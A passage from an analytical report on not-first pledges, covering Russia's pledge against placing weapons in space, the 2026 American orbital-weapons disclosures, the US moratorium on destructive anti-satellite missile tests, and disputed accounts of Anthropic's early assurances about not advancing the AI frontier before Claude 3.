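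Under the definition in Russia's own draft treaty, whether the object was a weapon depends on what it was for. Tracking stations can measure an object's path and speed, and this one's speed counts against Russia. An inspection satellite normally approaches slowly, to see well and avoid a collision, while a fast release makes more sense for a projectile. The object might also have been a target for testing sensors, though Russia does not seem to have offered that explanation. The American account is more likely, but nobody outside Russia has examined the object, and nobody can determine its designers' intentions from the ground.

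Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, accused Moscow of hypocrisy for promoting arms control in space while continuing its own weapons programme. If the US government was right about the object, Russia had been the first to place a weapon in space, and the other states that had made the pledge were no longer bound by it. None of them seems to have drawn that conclusion. Most were unable to place weapons in space anyway, and states friendly to Russia did not want to endorse an American accusation.

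### The nuclear accusation of 2024

In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing a space-based anti-satellite weapon. Its spokesman John Kirby said that Russia had not deployed the weapon and that deploying it would violate the Outer Space Treaty. News reports, and later American officials, identified it as a satellite carrying a nuclear device.

Such a device would do its damage mainly by radiation, because orbit has almost no air to carry a blast. Some satellites would fail at once. The Earth's magnetic field would also trap electrons from the explosion, which would degrade other satellites' electronics for weeks or months. The United States learned this in July 1962, when a nuclear test called Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, disabled several satellites. The device would also damage Russian and Chinese spacecraft, so Russia would have little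 reason to set one off except in an extreme crisis, though it might still find the threat useful.

President Putin replied that Russia had always opposed nuclear weapons in space, and his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that it had not deployed any. Kirby had also said that the weapon was not yet in orbit, so neither statement contradicted him. The disagreement was about development, which neither the Outer Space Treaty nor Russia's pledge restricts. A state could design the device, build it and store it beside the launch pad without breaking either commitment.

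Mallory Stewart, an American assistant secretary of state, came closest to offering public evidence in May. She described a satellite that Russia had launched in February 2022 and that was in a high-radiation orbit no other spacecraft used. Russia had said it was there to test electronics, but Stewart said the radiation was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described. She did not claim that the satellite carried a warhead. The odd orbit and poor explanation justify suspicion, but outsiders cannot tell from them how far a weapons programme has advanced or whether Russia intends to launch a weapon.

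### Two drafts in the Security Council

The United States and Japan took the issue to the UN Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Their draft reaffirmed the treaty obligation not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. Russia and China proposed an amendment to extend the text to weapons of every kind, and when the amendment failed, Russia vetoed the draft. Less than four weeks later, a Russian draft that covered all weapons also failed in the Council.

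| Security Council vote | Subject | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024, Russian and Chinese amendment | All weapons in space | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 24 April 2024, American and Japanese draft | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 (China) |
| 20 May 2024, Russian draft | All weapons in space | 7 | 7 | 1 |

American officials asked why Russia would veto a reminder of a rule it meant to obey, and took the veto as a sign that Putin's assurance was false. But the draft also covered development, which the treaty does not forbid. A government planning a nuclear device had the most to lose from that addition, although one with no such plan might still have vetoed the draft to deny its rival a diplomatic victory. The veto is some evidence for the American accusation, but weaker evidence than American officials claimed.

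The United States was also protecting its freedom of action when it opposed the wider texts. Those texts would have committed it politically to keeping conventional weapons out of orbit, and within a year it was planning to put interceptors there. Russia could therefore fairly accuse the United States of wanting to ban only weapons it did not intend to build. The United States could fairly accuse Russia of hiding a specific danger behind a general ban that nobody knew how to verify.

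During the debate in May, the American representative, Robert Wood, also said that Russia had launched a satellite on 16 May that was probably an anti-satellite weapon and was in the same orbit as an American government satellite. This was closer to an accusation of breaking the pledge than the claims about the nuclear device were, because it concerned a weapon already in orbit. By Wood's account, Russia had put it there four days before asking the Council to support a ban. Russian officials dismissed the claim as fake news. The public evidence was again thin, consisting mostly of the satellite's orbit and its resemblance to earlier Russian satellites.

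### Russia's denials in 2026

The nuclear accusation returned in November 2026, when German media reported that Russia was preparing to launch a spacecraft with a nuclear warhead, according to Life.ru's *«Абсурдные домыслы»* (2026). Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of Russia's foreign ministry, called the reports absurd. She said they were meant to justify German steps towards placing weapons in space and the billions that Germany would spend on them, according to *МИД опроверг сообщения о планах России разместить ядерное оружие в космосе* (2026), from the state news agency РИА Новости.

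On 4 December she again said there was no evidence for the accusation. This time she called it a distraction from American ambitions in space, according to Lenta.ru's *Захарова сочла бездоказательными заявления о планах России вывести в космос ядерное оружие* (2026). As reported, neither comment came with anything a foreign government could check, such as an offer to let inspectors see a satellite before launch.

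In September, Zakharova also listed the claim that Moscow was developing anti-satellite weapons among Washington's "absurd" accusations, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026). But Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in November 2021. If Reuters paraphrased her correctly, her denial is too broad to be true, so other governments have less reason to rely on the narrower denials about nuclear weapons.

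### The American announcement

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, told a military conference near Washington that the United States now had "on-orbit space control weapons capable of defending the joint force". The joint force is the American armed services acting together, and space control means protecting one's own use of space and denying it to an enemy. Asked afterwards what he meant, Meink said only that the phrase was "very well thought out" (Smith 2026, *Meink*).

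He declined to say whether the weapons were kinetic, meaning that they damage a target physically, or worked by other means such as electronic interference. He also would not say whether the United States had tested them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Space Force reveals it has weapons in orbit at Pentagon conference*, he reasoned that acknowledging a capability can strengthen deterrence, while technical details could undermine it. Rabin had likewise told Warnke in 1968 that a deterrent needed public acknowledgement.

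Outside experts could only guess at what was in orbit. Smith reported that Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, had suggested on X that Meink might have meant jammers, which interfere with signals and leave no debris. *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit* (Dinner, 2026) quotes a military anecdote about someone who "waged electromagnetic warfare", but that could equally describe a jammer on the ground. Aviation Week's *U.S. Puts Its Orbital Weapons On The Record* calls the weapons co-orbital, a term for devices that share an orbit with their target. Both descriptions could be true, since a satellite could approach another and jam it from close by.

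Samson thought it important that the statement was the first public acknowledgement of "an actually designed weapon" in space. Officials had previously talked about satellites that could be turned against others. Observers usually have to infer the purpose of a dual-purpose spacecraft's robotic arm or fast release, but here the owner has called the device a weapon and said that it is in orbit.

### Had somebody now been first?

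Meink's statement supplied many of the details that the pledge leaves unspecified. It identified the rival, came from that rival's own minister, and made clear that the weapons were in outer space. It did not give the type of weapon or the date it arrived there, and Russia's position depends on both.

Samson told Smith that Russia and China already have jammers in space, citing her foundation's annual report on such weapons. Russia's draft treaty counts a device built to disrupt other satellites as a weapon. If Samson is right and Russia applied that definition to the American weapons, it would have to apply it to its own too, and whichever country launched first would have ended the restraint.

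| What counts as a weapon | If the American weapons are jammers | If they are kinetic |
|---|---|---|
| Anything built to destroy, damage or disrupt | Whoever launched a jammer earlier was first, possibly Russia | Russia was first if its jammers were there earlier |
| Only devices that damage a target physically | Nobody has yet been first, unless the 2020 object was a weapon | The United States was first, unless the 2020 object was a weapon |

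Russia can make a straightforward case against the United States only if the American weapons are kinetic, the definition is narrow and the 2020 object was harmless. It could also make a case under the broad definition, but it would have to prove dates that both governments keep secret. A finding that Russia had been first would be worse for Moscow than a finding that the condition for releasing it from its pledge had not been met, because it would mean that Russia had broken the pledge while still bound by it.

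### Russia's reply

Zakharova responded for Russia on 15 September, calling Meink's words the first confirmation by American officials that the United States had space-based weapons. She also called them direct proof that it was carrying out a policy of placing weapons in space and using them in combat, according to РИА Новости's *МИД прокомментировал заявления главы ВВС США об орбитальном вооружении* (2026). Her word for placing, *razmeshchenie*, also appears in the Russian name of the pledge. She had accused the United States of the act that would end Russia's restraint, but the reports of her comment contain no suggestion that it had ended.

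Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Meink's announcement was not news to Moscow and that the United States had not notified Russia of any such deployment, according to АиФ's *Рябков* (2026). His remark differs from Zakharova's but is consistent with it, because a government can know something that its rival has never confirmed. It is awkward for Moscow, however, because if Russia already knew about American weapons in orbit, it had been promising not to be the first to put weapons there while believing that the United States already had.

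Ryabkov may have been exaggerating, since few officials like to admit that a rival has surprised them. Or he may have meant only that Moscow had long suspected it. Even so, nothing in his remark suggests that Russia was waiting for proof before deciding what its pledge allowed.

### The pledge after September

Before Meink spoke, Russia had already decided to take its space resolutions to the General Assembly. The parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reported the plan on 20 August in *Россия внесет в ООН проекты резолюций против гонки вооружений в космосе* (2026). The day after the announcement, Zakharova said the resolutions would go forward in October, so Russia had at least had a chance to reconsider.

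In October Russia's diplomats spoke mainly about a complete ban. Russia and Belarus told the Assembly's First Committee that they opposed placing any weapons in space, and they criticised America's Golden Dome programme, according to Вести.ru's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*. On 21 October Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, urged states to accept domestic and international legal obligations not to place any weapons there. His remarks, as quoted in РИА Новости's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026), do not include the word "first". A ban without that word would avoid the question of who had already gone first, but it would also require the United States, and perhaps Russia, to remove something from space.

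The clearest reaffirmation came on 11 November from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, the military alliance that Russia leads. Two months earlier, Russia's foreign ministry had said it had proof that the United States was placing weapons in space. In a declaration published on the Kremlin's website, the alliance's leaders restated their commitment not to be the first to deploy weapons in space and invited all other states to consider joining them. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *集安组织成员国坚守承诺 不首先在太空部署武器* (2026), from the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik agency, quotes the passage. The leaders also called the initiative an effective measure for preventing an arms race in space.

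Taken literally, the two statements are hard to reconcile. The alliance may have reused a paragraph from earlier declarations without much thought, as diplomats often do. Israel's cabinet similarly answered Vanunu's photographs with its usual formula in 1986. Still, Russia heavily influences what the alliance publishes and could have had the paragraph removed or rewritten.

The announcement did not visibly change the number of states behind the pledge either. In October RIA Novosti counted 37, the same as in the resolution of December 2025. The autumn votes in the Assembly are a cruder measure of opinion, because Russia's text also backs its draft treaty and most Western governments already opposed it. So even a large swing in the 2026 vote would reveal little about whether governments thought Washington had been first.

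### December: more weapons, same position

On 1 December President Trump reportedly said that the United States was testing weapons in space. In the fuller quotation in *特朗普称美国“在太空中测试武器”* (2026), from China's state news agency 新华网, he mentions only a great deal of testing "in space", so his remark added little detail to Meink's. The Pentagon confirmed the same day that China had recently tested a space-based weapon, according to *Pentagon says China recently tested a space weapon* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News.

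A Chinese weapon in space would release Russia from its pledge just as an American one would. But Russia and China wrote the draft treaty together, and Russia has strong reason not to accuse China. In her comment of 4 December, as Lenta.ru reports it, Zakharova attacked only the United States. She said that security in space was deteriorating fast and that this made talks on a ban on placing weapons there more relevant.

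She also said that American actions were bringing the world closer to a dangerous point of no return, according to RT на русском's *МИД* (2026). She still placed that point in the future, nearly three months after Washington had said that it had weapons in orbit.

### Why Russia has not declared itself free

One explanation is that the pledge was always more useful to Russia in diplomacy than as a limit on its forces. The record since September fits this well. Russia cited Meink's statement to argue for its resolutions, and Ryabkov's remark suggests that the American weapons had not mattered to the promise before either. Samson had predicted that Russia and China would treat the statement either as another example of American misconduct or as a justification for their own weapons. In public, Russia has so far treated it as misconduct.

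This explanation is weak because it assumes Russia is not restraining itself. A government that valued the pledge as a real limit might also have kept it after one ambiguous announcement, because it did not want to start an arms race. Russia has reason to fear one, since its space industry is poorer than America's. Western experts suspected much the same motive behind Andropov's promise in 1983. The accusations of 2020 and May 2024 count against real restraint, but they are not conclusive because the public evidence for both is incomplete.

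The word "weapon" may be too vague for anyone to be declared first. That vagueness would give Russia a reason to leave the accusation general, since any precise account of what the Americans had done would invite a comparison with Russia's own satellites. It cannot alone explain Russia's behaviour in September, however, because the United States had used the word itself and Zakharova had accepted it without asking whether a jammer counts.

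Russia also gains by waiting. The pledge sets no deadline for responding to a rival's act, so Russia can cite Meink's words in five years as easily as today. If it declared now that the pledge no longer bound it, it would alarm other governments, embarrass the states that had joined the initiative at its request, and give the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme. It would gain nothing unless it had a weapon it wanted to place in space openly. If it wants to place one secretly, the announcement would draw attention to it.

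This last explanation seems the strongest, because Russia would lose more by renouncing the pledge than by repeating it, whether it is honouring the pledge or secretly violating it. Russia's repetition of the pledge is therefore very weak evidence of what it has in orbit. Russia may even have concluded privately that the pledge no longer binds it and told nobody, as the pledge allows.

Zakharova commented in December, less than three months after Meink's announcement, and governments can take much longer than that to change a policy they have held for twenty years. But Moscow has kept a space pledge before after an event that arguably released it from the commitment. It stood by Andropov's promise after the American anti-satellite test of 1985.

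### Space-based interceptors

The next test will probably come from Golden Dome. Its Space-Based Interceptor programme is meant to put weapons in orbit that can destroy missiles in flight. In August General Michael Guetlein, the director of Golden Dome, said that contractors had completed the first phase of the interceptor work, which covered design and component tests. Meink said in September that the programme had gone from an initial contract to "flight-ready hardware" in less than a year. The contractors still have to build prototypes, show that these work in space and connect them to the rest of the system. The Jerusalem Post gives 2028 as a possible date for an initial operational capability. The Pentagon has not said that any interceptor is in orbit.

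If the interceptors are launched, Russia will find it harder to keep the trigger vague. An interceptor that hits its target is a weapon under both the broad and narrow definitions, and it has no civilian use. Under the Russian-Chinese draft, a single prototype would count as placed if it completed an orbit, which might happen well before 2028, but not if it went up and came straight down.

Other countries would also be able to see much more. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while a long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes after launch. At any moment most interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world, so a system designed to hit missiles while their engines burn would need at least hundreds of them. The United States could perhaps conceal the purpose of one prototype, but it could not hide a fleet that size, and the launches would reveal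 the dates that Meink withheld.

Russia could still respond without abandoning its pledge. The interceptors would threaten its nuclear missiles, which it regards as the foundation of its security. Its most practical responses would be more missiles, or ground-based weapons that could attack the interceptors, and the pledge covers neither. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many interceptors at once, but even if Russia were released from its pledge, the Outer Space Treaty would still forbid it to station a nuclear weapon there.

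## The moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests

Russia can keep repeating its pledge partly because outsiders cannot tell what most satellites are for. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and did not make the promise conditional on what other countries did. Outsiders can check whether it keeps this promise without knowing what a satellite is for.

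### What a destructive test leaves behind

In a direct-ascent test, a missile flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft toward a satellite without entering orbit itself. The test is destructive if the satellite breaks up. Four countries have carried out destructive tests, all on their own satellites: the United States, Russia, China and India.

A satellite in low orbit travels at more than seven kilometres a second, and when a missile destroys it, most of the fragments keep enough of that speed to stay in orbit. They spread out along the satellite's old path, where radars run by several governments and some companies can follow the larger ones and trace them back to the place and time of the breakup. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* therefore describes these missiles as immediately attributable, unlike jamming or cyberattacks.

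Debris from a test can also remain as evidence for decades. China's January 2007 test produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 2,773 catalogued pieces still in orbit from anti-satellite tests by all four countries, out of an original 6,904. Most of those remaining are from the 2007 test.

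Russia's test prompted the American promise. On 15 November 2021, Russia fired a ground-launched interceptor called Nudol at a defunct Soviet satellite. US Space Command counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris that day, according to Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, and later counts passed 1,800. The seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules. The following June, the station had to move to avoid some of the debris. US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says the test also endangered the crew of China's Tiangong station. Russia had tested Nudol several times before, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*, but had aimed at empty points in space.

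### A promise without a trigger

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American commitment on 18 April 2022 at a Space Force base in California. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), the country will not carry out "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" and wants to make this an international norm.

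People usually call the promise a moratorium, although it has no end date. It would still apply if Russia destroyed another satellite tomorrow. Because the promise does not depend on what rivals do, it does not need to specify which rivals count, what would show that one of them had acted, or who would judge. The Israeli and Russian pledges do not specify any of these, although they do depend on what rivals do.

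In 1985 Congress tried a conditional version, barring American tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow held off, according to the Lowy Institute. The next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. The law depended on a rival's conduct, as a not-first pledge does, but its trigger was fairly easy to observe. Russia's pledge is so hard to apply less because it is conditional than because other countries often cannot recognise the act of "placing a weapon".

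The promise is easy to withdraw, however. Congress has never made it law, and any administration can drop it.

### Who has joined

Nine countries had made the same promise by the end of 2022: Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and France. SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* records that the Netherlands, Austria and Italy joined early the next year. The total, including the United States, had reached 38 by November 2024, according to Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), which the foundation keeps updating. It was still 38 in August 2026, when the *EU Statement in Subsidiary Body 3* (2026) noted that all EU members were among them.

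The United States is the only one of the 38 states in the moratorium that has ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, because Russia, China and India have not joined. Russia's pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space has a similar weakness, since almost none of the 37 states behind it could put a weapon in orbit without help.

The UN General Assembly took up the American idea on 7 December 2022 in *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), which calls on all states "to commit not to conduct" such tests. This is much firmer than the Assembly's request that states "consider the possibility" of making Russia's pledge, though neither resolution is legally binding. The resolution passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's roll call shows that Russia, China, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua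 and Syria voted against it. India and Pakistan were among the abstainers. Brazil, Indonesia and Viet Nam, which have made Russia's pledge, voted in favour.

Well over a hundred of the governments that voted for the resolution have not made the pledge themselves. Most have no anti-satellite missiles, so they may see no point in renouncing a test they could not carry out.

By the end of 2026 Washington had almost stopped mentioning its promise not to conduct these tests, though it does not seem to have withdrawn it. In a statement to the First Committee, the United States (2025) argued for non-binding measures in space without mentioning the one it had started. In July 2026 its delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour, and the Lowy Institute points out that the test promise was not among them.

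### What precision cost

Almost every term in the American wording narrows the pledge. "Testing" excludes possession, development and use in war. "Direct-ascent" and "missile" exclude jammers, lasers and anything fired from a satellite. "Destructive" excludes a shot at an empty point in space, so Russia could have made the same promise in 2020 and continued its Nudol programme unchanged.

The table applies the American wording to recent events, whether or not the state involved had made the promise. The last column uses the definitions in the Russian-Chinese draft treaty.

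| Event | Forbidden by the test promise? | Placement of a weapon in space? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia destroys a satellite with a missile, 2021 | Yes | No |
| Russia fires Nudol at points in space, before 2021 | No | No |
| Russian satellite releases a fast object, 2020 | No | Yes, if the object was a weapon |
| United States keeps weapons in orbit, announced 2026 | No | Yes, by the American description |
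| China fires a projectile from a satellite, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Jamming of satellite signals from the ground | No | No |

The Chinese test took place in late October 2026. China tried to intercept a missile launched from Earth with a projectile fired from an orbiting satellite, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said that China had tried to hide the test behind a launch from the ground. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, could not establish whether the ground-launched missile was the target or only a distraction, or whether the test had worked. The public learned of the test about a month later, from anonymous sources, whereas the Americans had counted the debris from Russia's November 2021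 test within a day.

One reason for the difference is that the Chinese test reportedly created no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). A state that wants to avoid attention can choose a weapon or a target that leaves little debris. Meink said on 5 December that the United States has also tested weapons in space, but he would not say what kind.

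Jamming is a more common problem. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes the jamming of satellite navigation as rampant, and the Secure World Foundation found that countries at war were using only non-destructive means against space systems. The promise therefore restricts only the testing of a kind of attack that nobody was using in those wars.

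The moratorium required little of the United States, which had already destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008. Secure World Foundation's *SWF Applauds US Policy to Commit not to Conduct Destructive ASAT tests* (2022) welcomed the declaration but said that it "solidifies what has been implicit U.S. policy since 2008".

The United States also still practises with similar technology by testing it against ballistic missiles, which the pledge allows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that missile defence interceptors and anti-satellite missiles need the same motors, guidance and control. A missile that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometres across the Earth can typically lift it about 1,000 kilometres straight up, high enough to reach many satellites. A satellite is often the easier target, because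 it follows a predictable path and rarely comes with decoys.

A country that has never hit a satellite gives up more by joining the moratorium than the United States did. Once it joins, it cannot show that its missile works against a real satellite, which the United States has already done. The NPT likewise favours the states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967.

The Lowy Institute article argues that a missile test that destroys something in orbit needs no definition. The destruction is clear, but what counts as a "test" is less clear. In 2008 Washington said it was shooting down a failing satellite to keep its toxic fuel from reaching the ground, but the Secure World Foundation lists the event as an anti-satellite test. A government that had made the pledge could likewise destroy a satellite and deny that it was testing anything. Everyone would still know that it had destroyed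 the satellite, and only its reason would be in dispute.

### The charge of hypocrisy

On 15 September 2026, the day after Meink's announcement, Zakharova called the moratorium "laden with hypocrisy". She said it did not affect the use of weapons the United States already had, or apply to the other anti-satellite systems the country wanted to develop, The Straits Times reported.

Both of her factual points are correct. The Secure World Foundation, one of the moratorium's strongest supporters, says that the promise does not prevent the development of such missiles or their use in a conflict. Whether this amounts to hypocrisy depends on what Washington claimed for the promise. Harris presented it mainly as a way to prevent debris, and the promise does forbid the kind of test that produced much of that debris. Washington has also accused Russia of hypocrisy. In a 2025 statement, it called Russia's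 resolution on no first placement "unverifiable, hypocritical".

Supporters reply that the moratorium was meant only as a beginning. The General Assembly called it an "urgent, initial measure" and recognised that other anti-satellite systems might do similar harm. The European Union argues that norms of behaviour and binding treaties complement each other. Debris also threatens every country's spacecraft, whatever the motives of the government that proposed the rule, and Russia's test endangered two Russians.

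This answer is good on debris but weaker on the arms race. More than four years after the moratorium began, no comparable promise about other weapons has followed, and the United States has announced weapons in orbit. Iran's representative in Geneva, Sayyadnejad (2026), told the UN working group in July that rules about behaviour may divert states from negotiating a treaty. This worry is serious, but the Russian-Chinese treaty had made no progress in the fourteen years before the moratorium.

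Russia also has little standing to criticize the gaps. Its own pledge doesn't cover ground-based missiles, and since its 2021 test it would give up almost as little by joining the moratorium as the United States did. The Lowy Institute article concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

### The record since 2021

As far as anyone knows, no country has destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did so in November 2021. CSIS's *2025 Space Threat Assessment* (2025) found no known test or use of anti-satellite missiles in the previous year, and a destructive test would be very hard to hide.

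The absence of destructive tests since April 2022 can be explained without the moratorium, because such tests were already rare. There were five from 1985 to 2021: two by the United States, in 1985 and 2008, and one each by China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. After the 1985 test, more than twenty years passed without another. If tests occurred at random at the average rate for 1985 to 2021, a gap as long as the one since April 2022 would happen slightly more than half the time. At the higher rate of 2007 to 2021, the chance would be about 29 per cent. These figures are rough, because governments do not schedule tests at random.

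Russia, China and India, the countries most likely to test, never made the pledge, and the United States had already gone more than fourteen years without a destructive test when it did. The moratorium might still have influenced the other three by making a test more damaging diplomatically, but there is no public evidence that any of them cancelled one for that reason.

They had other reasons to hold back. A state that has already hit a satellite has less to learn from another test. The Secure World Foundation argues that the missiles have limited military use, because the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites and destroying one satellite achieves less as countries move to large networks of them.

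The foundation's 2026 report discusses claims that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor, which would give its military a reason to try it on a real satellite. If China fired it only at empty points in space, and its officials cited the debris or the General Assembly's vote as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence of the moratorium's influence.

### Narrow and checkable, or broad and hard to check

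After years of opposing the Russian-Chinese treaty without offering an alternative, the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. According to Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, Washington and its allies then shifted the discussion from which objects were weapons to which behaviour was responsible. The focus on behaviour made the promise easy to check, but it left out most of the weapons the treaty was meant to cover. Russia's pledge is broad but hard to check.

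States could widen the American promise slightly to rule out deliberately breaking up a satellite with any weapon, whether fired from the ground or from orbit and whether or not they call it a test. Debris would reveal a breach just as it does now, although it might take longer to establish who was responsible for an attack from orbit. The promise would still not cover jammers or interceptors waiting in orbit, because they leave no debris.

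## Anthropic's early assurances about not advancing the AI frontier

The American promise on missile tests is a single published sentence that anyone can compare with what the country does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, does not seem to have published any promise to stay behind its rivals, but several people who dealt with it in its early years believed it had made one. When it released a model in March 2024 that it presented as better than its competitors', critics accused it of breaking its word.

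Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. They believed that AI safety research needed large, capable models because some dangers would appear only in such models. But a company that releases the best model gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which could leave less time for safety work. Anthropic's leaders acknowledged this risk in language that could be interpreted in many ways.

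### Published statements

The earliest statement that figured in the dispute comes from a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), published on 4 March. The host asked how Anthropic fitted into the race to build ever larger models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered, "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead", or trying to build models far bigger than other organisations'. He added that the company shouldn't try to increase hype about giant models, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

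Amodei was saying what he thought the company should do, and he was talking about building models. Anthropic had no product at the time, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, mentioned releasing models only as something it might do later. A model can also be better than its rivals without being bigger. "Reasonably close" could describe a model slightly ahead of its rivals, though most listeners would probably have taken it to mean slightly behind.

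In its strategy essay, *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic said it generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This is the closest published statement to the promise that critics later described, but Anthropic gave it as a reason for not publishing research. A reader could fairly expect the same reason to apply to releasing models, since a strong new product can also speed up the field. On releases, though, the company said only that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities".

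In August 2023 Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration that happened late last year", when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. Once that had happened, he said, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". He did not mention any earlier promise, but his reasoning resembles a not-first pledge, because he justified keeping up by saying that others had started the race.

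### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Anthropic had already held Claude back for about half a year. It probably gave up much publicity and investment by doing so.

Anthropic explained that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the model's distance from "the public state of the art" had shrunk. It thus tied the release to what rivals had made available, though only when describing a decision it had already taken. On LessWrong, an online forum popular with people concerned about AI risk, a commenter discussing Anthropic's essay took the sentence to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of any public model. He suggested that Anthropic might have been comparing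 Claude with unreleased models as well. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after the essay appeared, so any lead Claude had did not last long.

The same discussion included doubts about how much the delay had achieved. One participant suspected, with a probability of about 30 per cent, that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do and that this had helped to prompt ChatGPT. Another replied that a leak to a competitor still speeds up a race less than a public launch does. Both points are plausible, and there is no public evidence of what OpenAI knew. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to restrain itself in 2022, but it does not show that the company had promised to do so again.

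### What people said they had heard in private

The most specific report came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He said that Amodei had given him a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", as quoted in a comment on the April 2024 LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call*. The date of Moskovitz's conversation with Amodei is unknown. A critic who had seen Moskovitz's remark said that it later disappeared from the internet.

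Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, said after the Claude 3 release that he had discussed the subject with Amodei at length in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He came away believing that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its research, but would release only "second-best models" and catch up only after someone else had gone first. This would be a complete not-first pledge, with an act (releasing a more capable model) and a trigger (a rival's release of one). Branwen presented it as his impression of the policy and did not quote Amodei.

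Other reports are vaguer. In March 2023 the LessWrong commenter who had asked about the gap also wrote that an employee had recently told him, in "something like" these terms, that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the actual front. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, reportedly said that it wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities or intensifying the race. A later critic reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had also invested early in Anthropic, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

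Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, wrote in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call* that he had talked regularly with senior staff before joining and had never heard any of them give such an assurance. He recalled them saying that they wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, which he had always understood as general thoughts about strategy. Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. After seeing that employee's words in private, Hubinger said the participant had misdescribed them.

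Most of these recollections became public only after the release of Claude 3 prompted people to think back, and hindsight may have made some of them firmer. Hindsight cannot explain the employee's remark, because the listener wrote it down a year before the release. Together, the reports make it likely that people at Anthropic talked about staying slightly behind. They do not establish that Amodei promised it, because nobody has published a recording, a message or notes made at the time.

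Anthropic also seems to have told investors, in a leaked presentation, that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay behind. Branwen saw no contradiction, since a company could train the best model, keep it private and release a weaker one. He imagined a stable market with two leading companies, in which newcomers stayed away because either leader could undercut them with a model it had held back. Critics doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that planned never to sell the best product. The presentation is evidence that Anthropic wanted to train leading models, but on its own it doesn't show what Anthropic meant to release.

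### The release of Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, two years to the day after the interview in which Amodei spoke against racing ahead. In the announcement, reproduced in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company said that Opus, the largest of three models, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks", and wrote of pushing "the boundaries of AI capabilities". In its technical report, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, it claimed state-of-the-art results on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

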